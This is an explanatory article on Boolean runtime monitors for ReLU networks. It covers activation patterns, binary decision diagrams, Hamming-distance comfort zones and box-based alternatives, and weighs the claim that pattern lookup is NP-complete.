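# Boolean monitors for ReLU networks, and whether NP-completeness stops them from scaling

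## Activation patterns, Boolean formulas and the cost of a question

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside a deployed neural network and warns when an input, or the network's handling of it, looks unlike the training data. Boolean monitors are runtime monitors for networks of ReLU neurons, each of which is either on or off for a given input. The engineer building the monitor records which neurons were on and which were off for each training example, then stores these patterns as a Boolean function, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. The monitor then checks whether each new input's pattern is among those stored. Researchers disagree about how much computation this check requires.

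### From a ReLU layer to a string of bits

A network that classifies images passes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network gives the right class for most of the training examples. The last layer has one neuron per class, and the network outputs the class whose neuron has the highest value.

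In a ReLU layer the fixed function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns all others into zero. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) counts a neuron as activated if its value is above zero and as suppressed otherwise. If 1 stands for activated and 0 for suppressed, each input gives a layer of d neurons a string of d bits, called the input's activation pattern. The pattern is the same whether the values are read before or after applying ReLU, because ReLU(x) is positive exactly when x is.

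A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, u and v, and a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of three neurons. Neuron 1 computes u − 1, neuron 2 computes v − 1, and neuron 3 computes u + v − 1, each followed by ReLU. Four inputs give these results:

| Input (u, v) | Sums before ReLU | Values after ReLU | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2, −1, 2 | 2, 0, 2 | 101 |
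| (4, 0.5) | 3, −0.5, 3.5 | 3, 0, 3.5 | 101 |
| (0, 3) | −1, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2 | 011 |
| (2, 2) | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 111 |

Suppose that (3, 0), (4, 0.5) and (0, 3) are training inputs of one class and that the network classifies all three correctly. The training data produces two patterns, 101 and 011. After deployment, the network assigns a new input, (2, 2), to the same class. Its pattern is 111, which is not one of those two, so a monitor that accepts only patterns from training raises a warning.

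The inputs (3, 0) and (4, 0.5) share a pattern although their neuron values differ. This loss of detail is deliberate, because exact values hardly ever repeat and a monitor that stored them would reject almost every new input. Replacing the values with bits is a Boolean abstraction. In program analysis, an abstraction is a simpler description that covers all the concrete cases and usually some others. Zero is the natural threshold for ReLU, but *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also allows the threshold to be a neuron's average value on the training data.

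Three neurons have 2³ = 8 possible activation patterns, and each additional neuron doubles the number, so a layer of 40 has about 1.1 trillion. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, which can produce at most 60,000 patterns in that layer. The training patterns are therefore a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and a monitor needs a compact way to store them.

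### What the monitor is for

A classifier must normally output one of the classes it learned, even when the object belongs to none of them (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019, *Outside the Box*). Its answer also cannot be checked directly. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, contrast this with ordinary runtime verification, where a program can often measure the state of the system and test it against a specification. A perception system on the road has no independent record of whether the pedestrian is really there. Evidence of an error has to come from a second sensor, the laws of motion, consistency between successive frames, or the internal workings of the network.

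A network's own confidence is weak evidence that its answer is correct. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on MNIST digits. It assigned around 4,000 of them to some digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

Activation patterns offer a different kind of evidence. They show whether the way the network reached its decision has a precedent in training. In the 2018 paper's example, a network classifies a scooter as a car. If no correctly classified car in the training data produced the scooter's pattern, the monitor reports the decision as unsupported, and the vehicle can give more weight to its other sensors. Frequent warnings also suggest to developers that road conditions have drifted from the training data. A warning doesn't prove a mistake, though, because the network may well classify an unfamiliar input correctly. It may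 also misclassify an input whose pattern is familiar, in which case the monitor gives no warning.

These monitors read layers close to the output. The early layers of an image network respond mostly to local detail such as edges, which cars and scooters have in common, while later layers combine these details into features that help distinguish classes. Henzinger and colleagues explicitly assume that, near the output, neuron values are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. They cite earlier work in support, but how well a monitor works depends on how well this assumption fits the given network. Late layers are also often small. In the digit classifier of the 2018 paper, the fully connected hidden layers shrink from 320 neurons to 160, 80 and finally 40, and the monitor reads only the 40-neuron layer.

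### From a set of patterns to a formula

To write the stored patterns as a formula, give each neuron a Boolean variable: p₁ is 1 if neuron 1 is on and 0 if it is off, and likewise for p₂ and p₃. Three connectives suffice. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The pattern 101 corresponds to the conjunction p₁ ∧ ¬p₂ ∧ p₃, which is true for that pattern and for no other. The pattern 011 corresponds to ¬p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃. Joining the two with "or" gives a formula for the whole set:

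f = (p₁ ∧ ¬p₂ ∧ p₃) ∨ (¬p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃)

A formula of this shape, an "or" of several "ands", is in disjunctive normal form. Each distinct pattern in the training data adds one conjunction. In practice, the monitor keeps a separate set of patterns for each class, built only from training inputs that the network classified correctly, and checks each new input's pattern against the set for the class the network predicted.

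*Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (Randal Bryant, 1986) calls the bit strings on which a Boolean function has the value 1 its "satisfying set". The satisfying set of f is {101, 011}, so checking whether a pattern is in the stored set is the same as checking whether f is true for that pattern.

### Evaluation and satisfiability

Evaluating a formula means computing its truth value when every variable already has a value. For the pattern 111, we set p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 1 in f. Then p₁ ∧ ¬p₂ ∧ p₃ is 0 because p₂ is 1, and ¬p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃ is 0 because p₁ is 1, so f is 0. For the pattern 101, f is 1. Each evaluation takes a single pass over the formula.

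Deciding satisfiability, or SAT for short, starts from a formula whose variables have no values yet and asks whether any assignment of values makes it true. For f the answer is obviously yes, since each of its conjunctions spells out an assignment that works. But this ease comes from the way f is written. The same function can also take the form

(p₁ ∨ p₂) ∧ (¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂) ∧ p₃

in which every bracket is a constraint and an assignment has to meet all of them together. Nothing in this version displays a solution. One can find it by trying all eight assignments, but the same approach on a formula with 40 variables may need 1.1 trillion trials. Evaluation is as easy as before: put in 111, and the middle bracket fails.

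The same gap separates running a network from proving something about it. Running a network on one image takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. Verification usually means proving that every input within a small distance of a given image receives the same class as that image. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses activation patterns to state what a network should satisfy, describes this problem as NP-hard and reports that current verification tools cannot handle large image networks.

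### P, NP and the direction of a reduction

Complexity theory measures the difficulty of a problem by how fast the running time grows with the length of the input, taking the worst input of each length. A "problem" here is a family of yes-or-no questions, such as "is this formula satisfiable?" for every possible formula. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on inputs of length n is at most a constant times a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Evaluating a formula for given values of its variables is in P.

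The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because an assignment that makes the formula true serves as the certificate, and an algorithm can check it by evaluating the formula. That check is easy, but finding such an assignment may be hard.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that translates every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B also gives a fast algorithm for A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and so is 3-SAT, its restriction to formulas that join clauses with "and", where each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". A polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would therefore put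 all of NP in P. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives this consequence as a better reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists than the long record of failed attempts to find one.

To prove a new problem hard, one has to reduce a problem already known to be hard to the new one, meaning translate the known problem into it. A reduction in the opposite direction doesn't prove the new problem hard, because easy problems also reduce to hard ones. For example, checking whether a binary number is even reduces to Boolean satisfiability, which is NP-complete. A number ending in 0 becomes the formula q, which is satisfiable, and a number ending in 1 becomes q ∧ ¬q, which is not. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when the number is even, but evenness can still be checked by reading only the last digit.

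*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness in the right direction, by reducing satisfiability to a problem about networks whose neurons output only +1 or −1. The problem is to decide whether any input makes such a network, with two classes, output +1. It is in NP because one can guess an input and run the network on it in polynomial time. The reduction turns any formula that is an "and" of "ors" into a network that outputs +1 on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network problem is therefore at least as hard as satisfiability.

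If a problem is NP-complete, nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance of it, but that does not settle how long any particular instance takes. In 1986 Bryant wrote that every known approach to satisfiability took exponential time in the worst case. The exponential time hypothesis, proposed later, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT does. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm handles formulas with n variables and brackets of any fixed length in time 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)), up to a polynomial factor. That grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every constant c > 0 but faster than any polynomial, and P versus NP remains open. Long before this, programs called SAT solvers could handle most formulas that arise in practice. Many of them use conflict-driven clause learning,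 and Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), expects that the new algorithm will never beat that method.

### A diagram for two patterns

A Boolean function can be stored as a binary decision diagram (BDD) instead of a formula. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) describes this representation, which the 2018 monitor uses. A BDD is a graph with a starting node, called the root, and two end points, labelled 0 and 1. Each node except the end points tests one variable and has two arrows leaving it, one for each value of the variable. Following the arrows from the root leads to an end point, whose label is the value of the function. The variables come in the same order on every path, so no path tests a variable twice. To keep the graph small, nodes that test the same variable and have the same destination for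 each value are merged, and nodes whose two arrows lead to the same place are removed.

For the set {101, 011}, with the variables in the order p₁, p₂, p₃, the diagram has four test nodes. The root tests p₁. Its 1-arrow leads to a node L and its 0-arrow to a node R, both of which test p₂. L's 0-arrow and R's 1-arrow lead to a shared node that tests p₃, while their other arrows lead directly to the end point 0. The shared node's 1-arrow leads to the end point 1 and its 0-arrow to the end point 0. A full decision tree for three variables would have seven test nodes and eight end points.

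The lookup for 101 starts at the root and follows the 1-arrow to L, the 0-arrow to the shared node and the 1-arrow to the end point 1, so the monitor accepts. For 111, the path goes from the root to L and then directly to 0, so two tests are enough to trigger the warning. If the engineer also accepts 111, the diagram shrinks to three test nodes, because p₂ no longer matters once p₁ is 1 and node L drops out. The size of a diagram therefore depends on the regularities in the set, not just on the number of patterns. Satisfiability is also easy to check, because the function is satisfiable unless the finished diagram consists only of the end point 0.

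Cheng and colleagues state in their 2018 paper that a membership check on such a diagram takes at most linear time in the number of neurons in the monitored layer. Henzinger and colleagues replied in 2019 that membership reduces to satisfiability, which is NP-complete, and concluded that the method scales only to layers with a few neurons and does not suit systems with real-time constraints. Both statements are about looking up one string of bits in one stored set.

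## The first view: store the patterns in a decision diagram

Cheng and colleagues designed their 2018 monitor to detect when a network works "outside its comfort zone", meaning that it has to extrapolate far beyond its training data. An engineer builds the monitor once, after training, when the network's weights are fixed. In operation, the vehicle only looks patterns up. How often the monitor warns and how informative each warning is depend on which patterns the engineer stores in it.

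### Recording the patterns

The program that builds the monitor starts with an empty BDD for each class and runs every training example through the trained network. When the network classifies an example correctly, the program adds the activation pattern to the BDD for that class, if it isn't already there. The program skips misclassified examples, because a pattern that led to an error doesn't support later decisions. The digit network in the 2018 experiments classified 99.34% of its training images correctly, so the program skipped about 400 of MNIST's 60,000 training images.

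Separating the patterns by class matters when the network is wrong. If it mistakes a 4 for a 9, the monitor raises a warning unless the image's pattern is among those of correctly classified 9s.

Only the monitored neurons need to be ReLU neurons. The rest of the network can be any size and use other activation functions, because the monitor never reads it. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with the formal verification tools of the time, which could handle only small networks built from piecewise linear functions.

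### Enlarging the comfort zone

Exact matching is usually too strict. A new image of a 4 may closely resemble the training images and still produce a new pattern because one neuron's value fell just below zero instead of just above it. Cheng and colleagues therefore also accept patterns that are close to a recorded one, as measured by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two bit strings differ. The comfort zone of a class with radius γ contains every pattern within Hamming distance γ of some recorded pattern. With radius 0, it contains only the recorded patterns.

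The program enlarges the zone one step at a time, and each step adds every pattern that differs in one bit from a pattern already in the zone. Adding these neighbours individually would be slow. A 40-bit pattern has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and another 780 at distance 2, and each MNIST digit has about 6,000 training images. BDD software offers a faster way, called existential quantification, which handles all patterns in the set together. Quantifying a function f over the variable pⱼ produces a new function:

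∃pⱼ f = f[pⱼ = 0] ∨ f[pⱼ = 1]

Here f[pⱼ = 0] and f[pⱼ = 1] are f with pⱼ fixed at 0 and at 1. The new function is true for a pattern if f is true for at least one setting of bit j. It therefore accepts every pattern that f accepts, plus the copy of each with bit j flipped.

In Cheng and colleagues' example, the zone starts as {001}. The program quantifies over each of the three variables in turn, always starting from the original set. A dash marks a bit that may take either value.

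| Variable | Result | Patterns it covers |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | –01 | 001, 101 |
| p₂ | 0–1 | 001, 011 |
| p₃ | 00– | 000, 001 |

Joining the three results with "or" gives {001, 101, 011, 000}, which is the original pattern and its three neighbours. To reach radius 2, the program repeats the procedure on this set. Each step takes one quantification per monitored neuron and class, so enlarging all ten digit classes to radius 2 in a 40-neuron layer takes 800 quantifications. Their running time depends on how large the diagrams grow.

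In the small network from the previous section, the recorded patterns were 101 and 011, and the input (2, 2) triggered a warning because its pattern was 111. With radius 1, the zone also includes 001, 010, 100 and 111, so the monitor accepts (2, 2). It still warns about (0, 0), whose pattern is 000. With radius 2, the zone contains all eight patterns, so the monitor never warns.

The longer the patterns, the smaller the share of possible patterns a given radius admits. In a 40-neuron layer, radius 2 turns one recorded pattern into at most 821, so 6,000 recorded patterns yield fewer than 5 million of the 1.1 trillion possible ones. But the share rises quickly as the radius grows relative to the number of bits. Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, describe an early version of a hardware monitor that condensed a network's behaviour into 24 bits and accepted anything within a fixed Hamming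 distance of five typical strings. To keep false alarms low they needed a radius of 10, and the strings within that distance of just one typical string make up 27.1% of all 24-bit strings. No radius separated normal from abnormal behaviour well, and they abandoned the design.

### Choosing the neurons and the radius

According to Cheng and colleagues, a BDD can handle around 200 variables in practice. For a wider layer, the engineer monitors only the neurons that matter most for the decision. The engineer measures a neuron's importance by the derivative ∂n_c/∂nᵢ, which is how strongly the output for class c responds to a small change in neuron i, and keeps the neurons whose derivatives have large absolute values. If the monitored layer comes directly before a linear output layer, the derivative is the weight on the connection from neuron i to output c, so the engineer can rank the neurons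 directly from the weights.

Leaving out a neuron makes the monitor more permissive, because that neuron may then take any value. Suppose the small network scores the class as 2n₁ + 0.1n₂ + 1.5n₃, where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the values of its three hidden neurons. Neuron 2 has the smallest weight, so the engineer drops it. The recorded patterns 101 and 011 shrink to 11 and 01, and the monitor now accepts any input that turns neuron 3 on, including (2, 2). This is equivalent to quantifying over p₂.

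The number of neurons and the radius together determine how coarse the monitor is. Almost every new input looks unfamiliar to a monitor that is too fine, and none does to one that is too coarse. Cheng and colleagues choose the radius using a validation set of labelled images that the network did not train on and that should resemble the inputs it will receive in operation. They start at radius 0 and increase it until an unfamiliar pattern is likely to indicate a misclassification. They set no numerical threshold for "likely", so the engineer has to weigh false alarms against missed errors.

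### Results on digits and stop signs

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on two image classifiers. For the MNIST digit network, they monitored all 40 neurons of the last hidden layer and all ten classes. The other network recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). For that network, they built a monitor only for the stop sign, using 21 of the 84 neurons (25%) in the last hidden layer. The percentages in the table are theirs. The counts in the last column are calculated from those percentages, assuming 10,000 MNIST images (the size of the standard test set) and 240 stop-sign images.

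| Monitor | Radius | Images that trigger a warning | Misclassified share of these images | Errors among warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 82 of 766 |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 44 of 201 |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 19 of 60 |
| Stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 8 of 79 |
| Stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 7 of 36 |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 7 of 17 |
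| Stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 6 of 11 |

The digit network misclassifies 1.19% of the validation images overall, so at radius 2 an image that triggers a warning is about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as an average one. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that the monitor would raise no warning 99.4% of the time at this setting if the inputs in operation resemble the validation images.

A larger radius also makes the monitor miss more errors. An error rate of 1.19% means 119 errors in 10,000 images. The monitor flags 82 of them (69%) at radius 0, 37% at radius 1, and only 16% at radius 2. Going from radius 0 to radius 2 cuts the false alarms from 684 to 41, but it also lets 100 of the 119 errors through without a warning.

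The stop-sign monitor has a better trade-off. Raising the radius from 0 to 3 removes 66 of its 71 false alarms, and the monitor misses only two of the eight errors it flagged at radius 0. However, only 11 warnings remain, so one error more or fewer among them would change the proportion that are correct, 54.54%, by nine percentage points.

These are early results on small networks. Cheng and colleagues used the same validation images to choose the radius and to measure the outcome, which may make the chosen setting look slightly better than it is. They included no images from outside the training domain, although the monitor is partly meant to detect unfamiliar conditions. They also tried the method on a system that identifies the car in front on a highway, but they give no figures for it.

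### What a warning guarantees

Cheng and colleagues claim a linear bound on lookup time that does not depend on how many patterns the BDD contains, so enlarging the comfort zone does not change the bound. They repeat the claim in their 2023 tutorial and add that reordering the variables before deployment can make the diagram smaller and save memory.

They also claim that the monitor's report of an unseen pattern "is always genuine". Enlarging the zone only adds patterns, so the zone contains every pattern that a correctly classified training example of the class produced. If a new pattern lies outside the zone, no such example produced it or any pattern within distance γ of it. This holds with certainty, without any assumption about how likely different inputs are. A detector that is itself a trained model can give only a probability, which may no longer hold when the road differs from the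 test data. Cheng and colleagues expect this certainty to make their monitor easier to certify for safety-critical systems.

A warning can be genuine even when the network is right. At radius 2 on MNIST, 41 of the 60 warnings were for images that the network had classified correctly. The input may also look normal. If a neuron's value is close to zero, a change in lighting too small to notice can switch the neuron on or off and produce a new pattern.

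The guarantee also covers only warnings, which show that a decision has no precedent in the training data. Without a warning, the decision may still lack a good precedent. In the small network, the input (300, 0) has the same pattern, 101, as the training input (3, 0), so the monitor accepts it even though it is far from all the training data. Enlarging the zone makes the monitor also accept patterns that no training example produced.

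This limited certainty can still be useful in a safety argument. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents an open-source toolbox that includes the BDD monitor, and explains the monitor's role in the argument for a network's safety. The overall goal, that the network functions correctly, is divided into goals for data preparation, training, testing and operation. The monitor supports the goal for operation. A proprietary version of the toolbox helped assess a highway driving component that Audi developed.

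Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020), in *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, used the toolbox on a network that checks photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. They monitored a layer of 512 neurons and compared each pattern with those from training by Hamming distance. A few images had patterns with no match in the training data, yet the network classified them with at least 92% confidence. The monitor therefore gave information that the confidence score did not, although high confidence on an unfamiliar pattern is a fault only if the classification is wrong. Their application also uses the stored patterns to show doctors training images whose patterns resemble that of the patient's image, so that the doctors can judge the network's answer for themselves.

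### Allowing for small disturbances

False alarms became a practical problem when Chih-Hong Cheng, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, deployed monitors of this family on a laboratory race track. The network used camera images to compute waypoints, the points a vehicle should steer towards. Slight variations in daylight triggered warnings when nothing unusual was happening. Cheng found that enlarging the zone with validation data did not solve the problem, and considers even a 1% false-alarm rate unacceptable for autonomous driving.

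*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* replaces the single value recorded for each neuron with a lower and an upper bound on the values the neuron could take if the training input changed slightly. The engineer sets the size of the allowed change, Δ, and the layer where it occurs, which is either the input or a later layer before the monitored one. Cheng's implementation computes the bounds with interval bound propagation, which passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network. These bounds contain every value the neuron could take under the allowed change, but they may be wider than necessary.

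The program then compares the bounds with the neuron's threshold, which is zero in the simplest case. If the lower bound is above the threshold, the neuron is on for every allowed change, so the program records a 1. If the upper bound is at or below the threshold, it records a 0. If the threshold lies between the bounds, the program records "don't care", and the monitor accepts either value.

In the small network, suppose each coordinate of the training input (4, 0.5) can vary by up to 0.6. Neuron 1 computes u − 1, which lies between 2.4 and 3.6, so its bit is 1. Neuron 2 computes v − 1, which lies between −1.1 and 0.1, so its bit is "don't care". Neuron 3 computes u + v − 1, which lies between 2.3 and 4.7, so its bit is 1. The recorded pattern is 1–1, which covers 101 and 111. A pattern with m "don't care" bits stands for 2ᵐ bit strings, but its BDD doesn't have to list them because it leaves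 out the variables for those bits. For example, 1––0 becomes p₁ ∧ ¬p₄.

This method enlarges the set more selectively than Hamming distance does. A Hamming radius of 1 allows any single neuron to flip, including one whose value is nowhere near the threshold. The perturbation bounds permit either value only for neurons that the allowed change might flip, but they do so for all of these neurons at once. Cheng proves that the robust monitor never warns about an input that lies within Δ of a training input in every coordinate. It therefore gives no warning about an adversarial image (one with tiny, deliberate alterations that mislead the network) if the image is that close to a training image.

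On the race track, the best standard monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images, and robust monitors reduced this to 0.125%. At ten images per second, the frame rate in an example from the 2023 tutorial, false alarms would fall from one about every 16 seconds to one about every 80 seconds. Detection of conditions absent from the training data, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, stayed roughly the same. Some other monitors raised no false alarms but hardly ever gave warnings. Cheng calls the evaluation preliminary and gives no detection rates. The method works both for on/off patterns and for monitors that record only each neuron's lowest and highest value, and Cheng doesn't specify which kind produced these figures. They are evidence for the perturbation bounds rather than for the BDD.

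Cheng also extended the monitor to use two bits per neuron. Three thresholds, c₁ < c₂ < c₃, divide a neuron's possible values into four intervals, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the perturbation bounds span several intervals, the monitor accepts all their codes. The additional bit can separate moderate from extreme activation. With thresholds of 0, 1 and 10 for neuron 1 in the small network, the training input (3, 0) gives that neuron the code 10 and the distant input (300, 0) gives it 11, so the monitor can now distinguish them.

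This precision uses two BDD variables per neuron, so the practical limit of around 200 variables covers only about 100 neurons. Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that Hamming distance also loses its physical meaning. The codes 01 and 10 belong to adjacent intervals but differ in two bits, while 00 and 10 differ in only one bit even though another interval lies between them.

### Later uses of the diagram

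In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) restore the meaning of Hamming distance by encoding successive intervals as 000, 001, 011 and 111, so that the distance between two codes equals the number of steps between their intervals. Before deployment, they use the BDD to look for weak spots in a monitor that accepts any input whose neuron values all lie within the ranges seen in training. A "corner" is a region where every neuron is near one end of its range. A layer of 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion corners, and the training data can fall in only a small fraction of them.

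The program stores the training patterns in a BDD, subtracts them from the set of all corners, and uses existential quantification to remove the corners close to a training pattern. Cheng and colleagues applied this to 40 neurons of a digit network and 84 neurons of a traffic-sign network. Each neuron needed at least two bits, so the BDDs had at least 80 and 168 variables. They then sampled points from 1,000 of the remaining corners. The digit network assigned many of these points to some digit with high probability, although no training image was near them. After the team retrained the final layers to spread the probability evenly in such regions, accuracy on the test images barely changed, from 98.8% to 98.84%.

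Some recent monitors keep the Boolean patterns but don't need a BDD. The final version of TERMon, by Sateesan and Dushku, compares eight summary measurements, such as the network's confidence and the average activity of a layer, with 20 thresholds each, which gives 160 bits. Each class has a single pattern of ones, zeros and "don't care" positions, and the circuit checks all ten classes at once, reaching a decision in two clock cycles. The monitor is good at detecting damage to the network. When random bit flips in the 32-bit weights had seriously reduced accuracy, it flagged between 66.5% and 100% of the network's decisions. It is much weaker on unfamiliar inputs. With a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it flagged only 13.6% of pictures of house numbers shown to a network trained to classify animals and vehicles.

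*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) brings Boolean monitoring to large language models. It uses sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each monitor is a small formula over the on/off states of selected features, averaging 3.8 features and 3.5 logic gates. The formulas reached an average accuracy of 80.49% across 24 classification tasks, and a language model running 1,000 of these monitors at once kept 97–98% of its normal processing speed. Evaluating Boolean functions alongside a network can therefore take little extra computation. However, these formulas learn to separate two labelled categories, whereas the 2018 monitor's comfort zone records what is familiar and needs no examples of what is unfamiliar.

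BDDs are still used for fast lookups. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports lower and more predictable execution times for BDDs than for other representations of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Thomas Henzinger, one of the critics of the 2018 monitor, also co-wrote *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025), which presents Clemont, a monitor that detects when a system treats two similar inputs differently. Clemont divides the input space into small cells and uses a BDD to record which cells past inputs have occupied. When a new input arrives, Clemont uses the BDD to check whether the input's cell or an adjacent one is already occupied, then checks any candidates with an exact comparison.

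Clemont's BDD has to do more than the one in the 2018 monitor, because it must add every new input while the system is running and also search neighbouring cells. Gupta and colleagues describe the BDD operations, including membership queries, as exponential in the number of variables, but say that modern BDD software scales very well in practice. In a test on 10.5 million records with 12 or 24 dimensions, the BDD version was fastest with few dimensions and large cells. On their smaller, real-world benchmarks, comparing each new input with all earlier ones was faster than every other method.

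## The second view: the check is satisfiability, so use boxes instead

Henzinger and colleagues also monitor a network's hidden layers and learn what is normal from correctly classified training data, but they keep the neurons' real values instead of reducing them to bits. Their monitor records the lowest and highest value of each neuron and warns when a new input's values fall outside these ranges. One of their arguments for this design is that looking up a pattern in a Boolean function takes too much computation. They reworded that claim within three months of first making it.

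### How the wording changed

Henzinger and colleagues posted *Outside the Box* on 20 November 2019 and revised it on 29 November and again on 19 February 2020. In the related-work survey of the 29 November version, they write that for the Boolean monitor "membership reduces to (NP-complete) satisfiability", and conclude that the method scales only to layers with a few neurons. They add that its running time depends on the data, so it is "not suited for monitoring systems with real-time response constraints". Both statements conflict with Cheng and colleagues' claim that a lookup takes at most linear time in the number of neurons.

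The February revision drops the conclusions about NP-completeness and real-time use and attributes the cost to operations on BDDs instead. But it still treats the lookup as a satisfiability problem. An unchanged sentence in the experiments section states that checking a vector of neuron values against a Boolean abstraction "reduces to satisfiability of a Boolean formula, which is expensive to decide".

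The paper appeared in the proceedings of the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI), with a publication date of 24 February 2020. Henzinger and colleagues thank the same two people there as in the February revision, but nobody by name in the November version, which suggests that the published text follows the revision. In their conference slides, they call the Boolean abstraction "expensive" and give this as the reason for using it only on a layer of 40 neurons. The slides don't mention NP-completeness. The November version of *Outside the Box* is therefore the one to cite for the NP-completeness claim.

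### Costs known in advance

There is a good case against the Boolean monitor even without NP-completeness. Before a vehicle goes on the road, its engineers have to show that every safety component fits in memory and responds in time. They can plan for this only if they can predict the monitor's memory use and response time from quantities they control, such as the number of neurons it reads.

There is no such figure for a Boolean function built from training data. If the function is written as an "or" of "ands", it grows with every new pattern. If it is stored as a BDD, its size depends on which patterns occur and on the order of the variables, and the only general limit is exponential in the number of neurons. For the same layer, one training set could produce a compact diagram and another of the same size could produce an unmanageable one. Retraining the network changes the patterns, so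 an update could make a compact diagram unmanageable or an unmanageable one compact. The engineers find out the diagram's size by building it, and the size is then fixed for that diagram.

A box needs two numbers per neuron, regardless of the number of training images. Checking a layer of d neurons against k boxes takes at most 2dk comparisons, so 84 neurons and ten boxes require at most 1,680 for any input. Henzinger and colleagues therefore describe the check as "data independent at runtime". In their method, the number of boxes depends on the data, but they fix it before deployment, and an engineer could set an upper limit on it before collecting any images.

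### Building and checking a box

Like the Boolean monitor, the box monitor learns from correctly classified training inputs. For each class, a program collects the vectors of neuron values at the watched layer, groups similar vectors into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. Each box has one interval per neuron, from that neuron's lowest value in the cluster to its highest.

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden ReLU neurons. Neuron 1 computes −0.2x + 0.8y and neuron 2 computes 0.3x + 0.6y. The training data consists of nine examples from two classes, here called A and B. For simplicity, each class forms a single cluster.

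| Class | Training inputs (x, y) | Values of neurons 1 and 2 | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.7, 0.2), (0.6, 0.2), (0.7, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1), (0.9, 0.2) | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | 0 to 0.04 and 0.27 to 0.39 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.6), (0.4, 0.6), (0.2, 0.7) | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.30 to 0.52 and 0.45 to 0.51 |

At runtime, the monitor compares the neuron values with the boxes for the class that the network predicts. In their talk, Henzinger and colleagues try two new inputs. The input (0.3, 0.7) produces the values 0.50 and 0.51, and the network predicts class B. Both values lie within B's intervals, the second exactly on the edge, so the monitor accepts. The input (0.2, 0.3) produces 0.20 and 0.24, and the network again predicts B. Since 0.20 is below 0.30, the monitor can reject the prediction without checking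 the second value.

A Boolean monitor would accept both inputs. The input (0.2, 0.3) turns both neurons on, as does every training example of class B, so its pattern, 11, occurred in training and only the size of its values is unusual.

Boxes have the opposite weakness, because they ignore how the neurons combine. In the three-neuron network from the earlier sections, the training inputs gave the values (2, 0, 2), (3, 0, 3.5) and (0, 2, 2), so a single box allows 0 to 3 for neuron 1, 0 to 2 for neuron 2 and 2 to 3.5 for neuron 3. The distant input (300, 0), which the Boolean monitor accepted, gives neuron 1 the value 299 and triggers a warning. But the input (2, 2), with the values (1, 1, 3), now passes, although no training input turned on all three neurons together.

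Clustering reduces this problem. If (2, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 3.5) form one cluster and (0, 2, 2) another, neuron 2 must be exactly 0 in the first box and exactly 2 in the second. The input (2, 2) gives neuron 2 the value 1, so the monitor warns.

Henzinger and colleagues form the clusters with k-means, which divides vectors into k groups so that each vector is close to the average of its group. They increase k step by step and measure the sum of the squared distances between the vectors and their group averages. They stop when an additional cluster reduces this sum by less than a chosen proportion τ, which was 0.07 in most of their experiments.

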